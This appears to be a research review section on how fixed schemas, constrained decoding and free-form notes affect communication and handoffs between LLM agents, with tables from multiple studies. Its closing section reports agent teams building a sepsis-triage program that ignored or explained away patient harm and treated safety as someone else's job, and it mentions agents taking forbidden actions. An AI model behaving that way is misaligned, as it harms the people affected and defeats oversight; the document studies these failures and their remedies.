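A record in a fixed format can satisfy its schema and still be false, a model may reason worse when it has to write in the format, and the schema has no field for information its designer did not foresee. Most of the research is on how formats affect reasoning, where early results were much worse than recent ones.

### How software makes a model follow a schema

The simplest way to get a structured message is to describe the format in the prompt, but the model may not follow the description. A program can check each message against the schema and have the model try again if it fails. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, which promotes a competing method, calls such retries expensive, slow and not guaranteed to work.

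The competing method is constrained decoding, which prevents format errors while the model is writing. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and constrained decoding sets that probability to zero for any token that would break the format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a record with one field, "value", which must hold a number. The record must start with an opening brace, but once the model has written the brace and the first letters of "value", the software blocks another opening brace. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, a version of GPT-4o trained to follow schemas did so 93% of the time, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%. The output can still break the schema if the model refuses an unsafe request or reaches its length limit before finishing.

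The probability of the blocked tokens goes to the tokens that remain. Suppose a record must state whether security has approved a release, the schema allows only "yes" or "no", and the right answer is "no". Without constraints, the model would write "no" 60% of the time, "yes" 20% of the time and "not sure" 20% of the time. Blocking "not sure" divides the other two probabilities by 0.8, so "no" rises to 75% and "yes" to 25%.

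Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version of this:

> P(right answer, constrained) = P(right answer, unconstrained) / *Z*

*Z* is the product of the permitted tokens' total probability at each step of the right answer. It is never more than 1, so blocking tokens cannot make the right answer less likely. The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, and that the schema permits the right answer.

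It also treats an answer that breaks the format as wrong, which is reasonable in an exam. But in a handoff, "not sure" might prompt the next agent to ask security, while a false "yes" could lead it to release the software. Constrained decoding also makes the false "yes" more likely in the example.

### Valid but false

OpenAI warns that a valid record can still contain wrong values. Its developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, adds that a model may invent values when its input is unrelated to the schema, because it always tries to fill in the fields. The system requires every field. If a brief names no reviewer but the reviewer field must contain text, the model has to write something there.

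A developer can avoid this by allowing the field to contain "null", meaning no value, and telling the model when to use it. But the next agent could not tell from a null whether the brief named no reviewer or the writer overlooked the name. A schema can also limit a port number to the valid range, but both 9009 and 9090 would pass, even if only one is correct.

In Zeng's relays, only about 1% of the weak model's JSON messages were invalid, so counting format errors would have made its relay look almost perfect, but about a quarter of the facts were missing or wrong after six hops.

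Fields make content easier to check. A program can read the new port from a record and compare it with the service's settings, whereas in prose it would first have to work out which number was the new port. But the schema does not make this comparison, so somebody has to write the check, and the program needs access to the settings.

### The dispute over reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fixed formats make models worse at solving problems. Five models were given seven tasks, including school-level word problems, a puzzle that requires joining the last letters of several names, and medical cases with 49 diseases to choose from. The models answered either in prose or in JSON with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over several wordings of the prompt.

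| Model | Word problems: prose | Word problems: JSON | Last letters: prose | Last letters: JSON | Diagnosis: prose | Diagnosis: JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 41.6 | 60.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 57.7 | 56.7 | 33.8 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 44.1 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 70.1 | 28.0 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
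| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | 56.8 | 39.0 | 22.9 | 53.0 |

Using JSON often lowered models' scores on the two reasoning tasks but raised every model's score on diagnosis. Tam and colleagues suggest that a format helps with classification tasks such as diagnosis because it narrows the possible answers.

"JSON mode" is a setting that ensures valid JSON but does not enforce a particular schema. On the last-letters puzzle, the three models tested in this mode scored between 1% and 8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo put its answer before its reasoning every time. Since a model writes from beginning to end, reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it.

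Some of the losses probably come from format errors more than from poor reasoning. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to the word problems had format errors that stopped a program from reading them. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Haiku scored 87%. But format errors cannot explain Llama's low score on the last-letters puzzle, because only 0.15% of its JSON answers to that puzzle had them.

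In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputes the findings on behalf of .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding. He points out that the prompts for prose and JSON mode were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama to "use the tool" without naming the tool, the fields or JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with constrained decoding than without it on all three reasoning tasks. On the last-letters puzzle, it scored 77% with constrained decoding and 73% without.

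The puzzle had 150 questions, so the difference is about six answers and could be due to chance. Both scores also come from a prompt that asked for JSON, so they measure the effect of enforcing the format, not of asking for it. Even so, they make it unlikely that JSON itself caused the fall from 70% to 28%.

Kurt also shows how much the score for prose answers can depend on the method used to extract them. Tam and colleagues had a second model extract the final answers. On one set of Llama's recorded prose answers, a strict text search counted 35% as correct, the second model 57%, and a more flexible search 61%. Agents that exchange prose have the same problem, since the receiver has to find the answer before using it.

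### Asking for a format and enforcing it

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. The study tested four formats on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. In six open-weight models, which anyone can download, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6.

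Newer closed models had almost no such loss. With a format specified in the prompt but not enforced by software, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano all did slightly better on average than in free text. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Enforcing an unusual format could still cause a large loss. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML, another format with labelled fields, but gained 2 with enforced JSON.

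Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding matched or outperformed unconstrained writing when the prompt and the expected format were the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), however, reports that requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. The proof does not rule out a loss like Llama's, because it assumes the reasoning stays fixed, and a constraint applied while the model reasons can change that reasoning.

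The loss seems to depend more on the model and the set-up than on structure itself. The closed models in Lee and colleagues' tests were small and inexpensive, so the strongest current models probably have little trouble with ordinary JSON. The loss matters most for agents that have to work something out as they write, such as planners and reviewers. The strong model in Zeng's test only had to restate a brief, and it lost almost nothing in JSON.

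### Reasoning first, fields afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely before it fills in the schema. The simplest way is to put a reasoning field before the answer field. OpenAI's system writes fields in the order the schema lists them, so the developer controls which comes first. *Let Me Structure Freely?* (PyData Global, 2025), a talk about Khan Academy's AI tutor, traces many of the problems with the tutor's structured output to field order.

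Another way is to have the model answer in prose, then convert the answer to the required format. Tam and colleagues found that this scored almost the same as prose alone for most models. Lee and colleagues also tested writing quality, using LaTeX, a typesetting markup language. Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but only 0.5 when it wrote freely and then converted the text.

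An earlier method by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) lets the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token, after which the software enforces the format within the same response. Models that produce hidden reasoning before they reply can get a similar benefit without a special method. Lee and colleagues found that hidden reasoning recovered much of the lost accuracy on problems with right answers. It did not help with writing in LaTeX, where Qwen3-32B lost 8.4 points with hidden reasoning.

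A format that leaves no room for reasoning can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 34% of a set of hard mathematics problems when the prompt included a long JSON schema. When the model had to submit its answer as a function call, a structured request to run a program, it wrote no separate reasoning first and solved only 10%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models are especially vulnerable because they may need to write out intermediate results, and a schema designed for software may have no suitable place for them.

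Converting prose into a record also risks the encoding loss that Zeng found with a weak model. When the small model SmolLM3-3B used hidden reasoning, it lost 6.5 points by writing directly in LaTeX and 12.9 by writing first and converting afterwards. This supports Zeng's suggestion that a strong model should write the first record. An agent could also check that record against the prose.

### Calling tools in plain language

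Agents also write structured messages to software. A tool call is usually a JSON record with the tool's name and any inputs. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaced this record with a plain list. The model first wrote down its thinking, then named every available tool and put "YES" or "NO" beside each one. A simple program read the list and ran the chosen tools.

Across ten models and 6,400 trials, the share of entirely correct choices rose from 69.1% with the models' built-in tool calling to 87.5% with the list. GPT-5 improved from 85.9% to 92.2%, and Kimi K2 from about 40% to 90%. Although the models' replies were longer, the list used 31% fewer tokens in total because the prompt no longer needed the formal tool definitions.

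This is weak evidence for free-form messages, because the list is itself a fixed format with one entry per tool and two permitted values. Johnson and colleagues also made choosing tools a separate step, required the model to think first, and made it consider every tool by name. Any of these changes could have improved the results without a change of format. A fairer comparison would put the same thinking and yes-or-no decisions into JSON.

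The trials also covered only 32 different user messages, from customer service and mental health support, and none of the tools took any inputs. To cancel an order, for example, an agent has to choose the right tool and supply the order number, and a list of yes-or-no answers has no place for that number.

### Formats that agents choose for themselves

In *Beyond Natural Language*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) let the agents pick the format. Two agents each held part of the text needed to answer a question, and the prompt encouraged them to use a format more concise than ordinary language. In the best case, where GPT-4 started a conversation with GPT-3.5 about HotpotQA questions, the average number of tokens fell 72.7%, from 346 to 94, and the answers improved slightly.

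In the other pairings and tests where GPT-4 spoke first, the saving was between 9% and 41%. Much of the 72.7% saving comes from an unusually wordy ordinary-language baseline. For the same questions, two GPT-4 agents needed only 145 tokens in ordinary language and 115 in a format of their choice. When GPT-3.5 spoke first, the agents still saved tokens, but their answers were about as good as with ordinary language or slightly worse.

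The agents' messages often named the receiver after an "@" sign, gave a short label for the kind of request, and then stated the content. Chen and colleagues noticed a resemblance to KQML and FIPA ACL, two languages that researchers developed in the 1990s for communication between conventional programs. An invented KQML message about the release might look like this:

```
(ask-one
 :sender release-agent
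 :receiver security-agent
 :content (APPROVED release-12 ?answer)
 :reply-with approval-question
 :language LPROLOG
 :ontology RELEASES)
```

The first line gives the kind of message, here a question that needs one answer. The last two lines name the language the content is written in and the ontology, an agreed vocabulary that defines terms such as "approved". Chen and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents use a shortened version of KQML that kept only the kind of message, the content and the receiver. They also tried the same fields in JSON. The table shows how closely the answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 1, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

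| Format | HotpotQA | WikiHop | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 0.69 (145) | 0.50 (238) | 0.43 (241) |
| Agents' own choice | 0.76 (115) | 0.52 (146) | 0.43 (142) |
| KQML | 0.76 (314) | 0.53 (368) | 0.28 (343) |
| KQML fields in JSON | 0.71 (346) | 0.53 (291) | 0.22 (385) |

The imposed formats used more tokens than ordinary language in every test, and the answers to NarrativeQA's questions about whole books were much worse. The savings therefore came from concise messages that suited the task, not from fixed fields. The score also measures only how well the current question was answered, not whether the message kept what a later agent might need.

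### What the designer did not foresee

KQML works only if both programs know the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has no term for an approval that expires on Friday, a conventional program cannot send such an approval until a developer adds the term. A language model could explain the expiry in a sentence, but a strict schema prevents this. In OpenAI's system, a record can contain only the fields that the schema lists.

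Suppose the schema for the release allows only "approved" and "not approved", and security approves the release on condition that it happens at night. Either value would mislead the next agent. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues excludes this case, because the schema does not permit the right answer. Constrained decoding would guarantee a valid record, but the record would still omit the condition.

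A designer can add a "conditions" field, but only after thinking of conditional approvals. A general notes field would cover cases the designer didn't anticipate, but later agents could shorten or reword the notes like any other prose, and a program that reads only the approval field would ignore them.

In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) argue that no single format can be efficient, easy to adopt and flexible enough for any subject. Their system, Agora, uses fixed formats for frequent exchanges and natural language for rare ones.

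If two agents expect to exchange the same kind of message repeatedly, they first agree on a protocol document, a plain-text description of the format and what its contents mean. For example, a "temperature" field with the value 38 is ambiguous unless both agents know it is in Celsius. Each later message includes a short code, computed from the document's text, that identifies the document. If the receiver already has a program for that format, the program handles the message without a language model. Otherwise, a model reads the document and replies, and it can write such a program if the messages keep coming. The agents use natural language for one-off requests and when a program fails.

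In a demonstration with 100 agents, this cost about a fifth as much as using natural language throughout. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, also describes Agora's benefit as making repeated communication cheaper while still allowing for unusual tasks. Lower cost does not mean that the messages lose less information, though.

Agora's return to natural language also depends on someone noticing that the fixed format does not fit. If security approved a release only for the night, but the program received just "approved", it would run normally and no error would prompt the agents to talk.

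## Handoffs in working systems

Agents in working systems can often reopen a file, run a test or reread the original request, which Zeng's relay agents could not do. A fact missing from a message may therefore do no harm. Teams can also fail for reasons unrelated to their messages.

### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected traces, complete records of what agents wrote and did, from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Experts read about 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure. Annotators who applied this list separately agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then labelled the full collection of more than 1,600 traces.

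Failures between agents made up about 32% of the total. The largest item in this category, at 13.2%, was a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own next action, so the 32% is not an estimate of how often information is lost as messages pass between agents. Failing to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8%, and withholding information that another agent needed for only 0.85%.

The last figure probably understates how often messages lose information. An annotator can label information as withheld only if the trace shows that one agent had it and another needed it. If a planner omits a requirement and the programmer then violates it, the most visible failure is that the program does not follow the task, and that failure belongs to a different category.

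A label also does not identify the cause of a failure. If a security approval is missing from a handoff, the schema may have had no field for it, the writer may have treated it as unimportant, or the instructions may have required a very short message. To show that the format caused the omission, researchers would have to change only the format and run the task again. Cemri and colleagues found fewer design and coordination failures in MetaGPT than in ChatDev, but more verification failures. However, the two systems differ in their roles and testing as well as in their messages.

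The list comes from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that hold private information and act for different people, and describes failures that the list doesn't cover. In that setting, one of those people may want their agent to withhold a fact from another agent.

### Do errors multiply in a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The study used nine models and kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same throughout.

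| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error amplification in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Agents working separately | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents debating with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Lead agent with helpers | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Lead agent with helpers who also talk to one another | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column gives an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong results compared with a single agent. The separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The other teams failed about as often as the single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the arrangements, such as efficiency, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

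The separate agents behind the figure of 17.2 never read each other's work, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them, so the figure cannot measure how much information is lost in messages between agents. A more relevant measure is how often an agent failed to use an established fact that it needed for its current step. The rate was 8.3% with a lead agent, 11.2% with debate, and between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents. By this measure, exchanging messages recovered more facts than it lost, probably because a second agent sometimes noticed what the first had overlooked.

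How much a team helped depended on whether the task divided naturally. On financial analysis, where agents could examine company filings, news and operations in parallel, a lead agent with helpers solved 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent solved 56.8%, while teams solved between 17.0% and 34.6%. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, although the crafting agent could have done both itself.

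### How much could better communication help?

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. In one task, miners dig up ore, a smelter turns it into bars and smiths make swords. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and the team's chat. Teams running on Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of 100 tasks. They completed 60% when one agent could see every message and coordinate the others, and 22.9% without any chat.

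Shu and colleagues treat the 60% as an upper bound on what better communication could achieve. A team that shared every observation might exceed it, because an agent that sees every message still does not know what nobody wrote down.

The gain of eight points is also uncertain. Several of the results for the special conditions, such as 22.9% and 28.6%, match whole numbers of successes out of 35 tasks but not out of 100, so the 60% may mean 21 successes out of 35. Ordinary teams completed 19 tasks in a set of 35 used for other tests, so if the two sets were the same, the improvement was two tasks.

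An analysis of the chat found 61 errors. In 23 of them, the message was out of date or redundant, as when an agent asked for sticks after the wizard had made the staff that needed them. Only nine were factual errors, such as calling gold ore by the game's name for gold nuggets. A schema with a fixed list of item names could catch that mistake, but it would not keep an agent's knowledge of the other agents up to date. That requires somebody to record each change and the others to read it.

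A good plan, written in advance by people, did not make up for the lack of chat. Teams with a plan but no chat completed 17.6% of tasks, no better than teams with neither. Shu and colleagues attribute this to agents waiting for steps that another agent had failed to finish. Mieczkowski and colleagues got a similar result when they froze their agents' shared record after planning.

### Taking over half-finished code

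The most realistic comparison of structured and free-form notes is KC and Budathoki's programming experiment, in which a second agent took over a first agent's work at 181 points. Overall success rates were nearly the same with either kind of note. Pooling the runs of all three models that took over, and grouping them by the state of the code at the handoff, shows more clearly what the notes helped with.

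| Code at the handoff | Runs per condition | Solved with files only | Full log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | 330 | 60 | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Already correct | 183 | 159 | 174 | 176 | 175 |
| Broke something that had worked | 30 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| All | 543 | 223 | 273 | 252 | 252 |

Structured and free-form notes each led to 252 successes. Free-form notes led to 29 more successes than files alone, and 17 of these came from code that was already correct. An agent with only the files sometimes broke a finished repair, presumably because it could not tell that the work was done. On unfinished code, structured notes led to four more successes than free-form notes in 330 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full log led to 13 more successes than structured notes.

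A program filled in several fields of each structured note, including the changed files, the last test command and its result. The model wrote the others, such as what remained uncertain and what to do next. Part of each note was therefore an exact copy, but this brought no overall advantage.

How much work the notes saved depended on the model that took over. The next table gives the median number of steps after the takeover and, in brackets, the median number of tokens the agent read (in millions). These figures exclude the work of writing the notes.

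| Agent taking over | Files only | Full log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99 (1.63) | 41 (0.81) | 53 (0.60) | 55 (0.66) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49 (0.74) | 21 (0.30) | 33 (0.32) | 39 (0.32) |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 175 (3.94) | 73 (1.66) | 123 (2.30) | 125 (2.30) |

The full log saved the most steps with every model. Although it made the first prompt much longer, Gemma and Devstral read fewer tokens in total with the log than with notes, because they had less to rediscover.

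Context often helped most after the first agent had seen a test fail and begun to respond. At these 31 points, Devstral solved 19.4% of tasks with files only, 35.5% with structured notes, and 38.7% with either free-form notes or the log. Gemma solved 38.7% with either files only or structured notes, but 32.3% with free-form notes. KC and Budathoki warn that notes can do harm when they omit crucial evidence or when the new agent trusts the old one's interpretation too much.

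Structured notes did better in some individual cases and worse in others. In a repair to Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, only the agent with structured notes succeeded. Its notes identified the bug and the relevant test, and recorded a doubt about the partial repair. In a repair to the testing tool pytest, the agents with the log and with free-form notes succeeded, while the structured notes left it unclear whether the code had passed its tests. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may have played a part.

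Every agent in this experiment also received the original task, with instructions to treat the notes as history and check important claims. A mistaken note could mislead an agent about what its predecessor had done, but the agent could still read the requirements in the original task.

### When less history is better

A full log did best in those tests, but it can also burden the agent that receives it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through software repairs. A strong model took over from a weak one, or the reverse. The new model always received the edited files, and the researchers varied what else it got. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol.

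| Share of tasks solved | Claude: weak to strong | Claude: strong to weak | GPT: weak to strong | GPT: strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7% | 54.6% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | 75.8% | 83.7% | 85.8% |
| Full history | 69.2% | 65.6% | 67.5% | 81.0% |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8% | 66.8% | 68.8% | 79.8% |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6% | 63.7% | 68.8% | 80.4% |
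| Edited files only | 72.4% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 75.4% |

(The scores of the models alone vary between columns because each comparison covers only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.)

A strong model taking over from a weak one did best when it received the weak model's files without its history. With GPT, dropping the history raised the success rate from 67.5% to 79.7%. A weak model taking over from a strong one did worst without the history, probably because a strong model's history contains useful reasoning, while a weak model's contains mistakes.

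A perfectly faithful handoff can lead to worse work than one that leaves things out if it preserves a bad line of reasoning, because real models seem to be misled by a weaker model's mistakes. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which describes an ideal reader.

With the Claude models, inheriting the history also cost more. A strong model that continued from a weak one's full history cost $1.61 per task on average. Starting again with the strong model cost $0.90, including the weak model's discarded work, and solved 79.2% of the tasks. With the GPT models, continuing was cheaper than starting again but much less accurate.

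In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz and colleagues tested how much history to pass on and who should condense it, but they did not test a summary with fixed fields. It would be sensible to pass on the files, the requirements and the test results, and to leave out the first agent's theories if that agent is much weaker than the second. They did not test that combination either.

### Passing on the work instead of an account of it

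Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends that a helper save its results in a file or another external store and send the lead agent only a short reference to them. This is meant to limit the retelling of results between agents, which Anthropic calls a "game of telephone". The article suggests the method especially for code, reports and charts, but does not measure how much information it preserves.

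In the hypothetical move to a new port, one helper might find 14 settings that still use port 8080. It could save the complete list to a file and report "14 settings need changing, two are unclear", along with the file's location. The lead then forwards the location to the agent making the changes, so no model has to copy the 14 entries. MetaGPT's message pool has the same advantage when an agent reads the requirements document directly, and so does having each writer prepare a summary from the full record.

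The short report still matters, because it determines whether anyone opens the file. If it left out "two are unclear", the lead might consider the search finished. The file can change after the message is sent, so the reference should identify a version. The receiver also needs permission to read the file, which may be a problem when the agents belong to different organisations.

When a message has to restate something, the writer can link each important claim to its source. For example, if a handoff says "security should review the release (brief, fourth sentence)" but the brief says security must approve it, the next agent can find the error by opening the brief. The link helps only if somebody follows it. A model can also cite a passage that doesn't support its claim, and checking only that a link exists would miss this.

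An agent can test some claims directly instead of relying on the handoff. For example, it can try to connect to port 9090 to learn whether the service is running there. That test does not show whether security approved the release, so the agent has to check the approval record or ask the security team.

### How one error spreads through a team

An error can reach an agent from several colleagues at once when they all read and reuse each other's work. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in the way epidemiologists model an infection. They count an agent as having adopted a false claim when it relies on the claim, even if it never repeats the wording. In each round, an agent that has not yet adopted the error does so with probability:

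> 1 − (1 − β*s*₁)(1 − β*s*₂)(1 − β*s*₃)…, with one factor for each colleague whose output it reads

Here *s*₁ is the probability that the first colleague holds the error, and β is the probability that a colleague who holds it passes it on in that round. In a team where all agents communicated directly, the best fit for β was 0.37. At that value, an agent that reads one mistaken colleague has a 37% chance of adopting the error in a round, and an agent that reads three has a 75% chance (1 − 0.63³).

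A second quantity, δ, is the probability that an agent holding the error drops it in a given round. Its fitted values ranged from 0 to 0.025 across four arrangements, so agents almost never recovered after accepting the error. By the end, the error had reached between 82% and 100% of the agents. In a layered arrangement, where work passes from one stage to the next, β was as high as 0.92. The wrong owner's name in Zeng's relay chains fits this pattern, since most chains carried it to the end.

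While only a few agents hold the error and each agent reads *k* others, the error spreads if β*k* is greater than δ. With β at 0.37 and *k* at 3, β*k* is 1.11. Since δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, agents could not stop the early spread in this model by correcting themselves later, however often they did so. Checking messages before other agents build on them lowers β. At the fitted δ of 0.025, a check would have to block about 98% of transmissions for the error to die out. A team that stops after a few rounds could use a weaker check.

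Xie and colleagues built a check of this kind. It sits between the agents, traces how claims derive from earlier messages, and intervenes when an error starts to spread, without changing how the team is arranged. It prevented the error from taking hold by the end in at least 89% of runs.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends recording where claims come from, and points out that agents find a claim more persuasive when it is repeated. Suppose three agents report the new port as 9009. A record of sources might show that all three copied the number from the same note, in which case their agreement is no better evidence than the note. To find out whether the number is wrong, somebody still has to compare it with the original brief or the running service.

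### A specification and someone to enforce it

An agent can also receive a requirement intact and leave it for somebody else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had single agents and teams build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, and all of them could read a shared workspace.

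The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average to $1,445. The cost limit allowed only 14 treatments, enough for at most half the cases. So the agents had to choose which goal to give up, knowing that a missed case would be fatal.

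With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1. *Aligning AI Teams* attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the complete program was safe. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

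Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies on this task:

| Change to the team | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Group chat | Partly closed it with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
| Agents review one another's work | Did not close it |
| Every programmer is responsible for safety | Did not close it |
| Manager publishes a safety specification | Modest and inconsistent help |
| One programmer is the safety lead | Reliable with three of the five models |
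| Specification and safety lead together | Reliable |

The specification gave every programmer the same written account of what the whole program had to achieve. If the teams had failed only because the manager's instructions left out the safety goal, it should have closed most of the gap. Its modest effect suggests that the programmers also needed to know who would act on the goal. The safety lead was responsible for doing so and had permission to change any file in the project.

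This supports publishing important requirements where every agent can read them. It does not support any particular format, because the study did not compare the specification with the same content in another form. It also fits the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which naming the owner of a missing approval prevented far more forbidden actions than mentioning only the approval. In the move to a new port, the brief could name the agent that must obtain security's approval and give that agent the power to stop the release.
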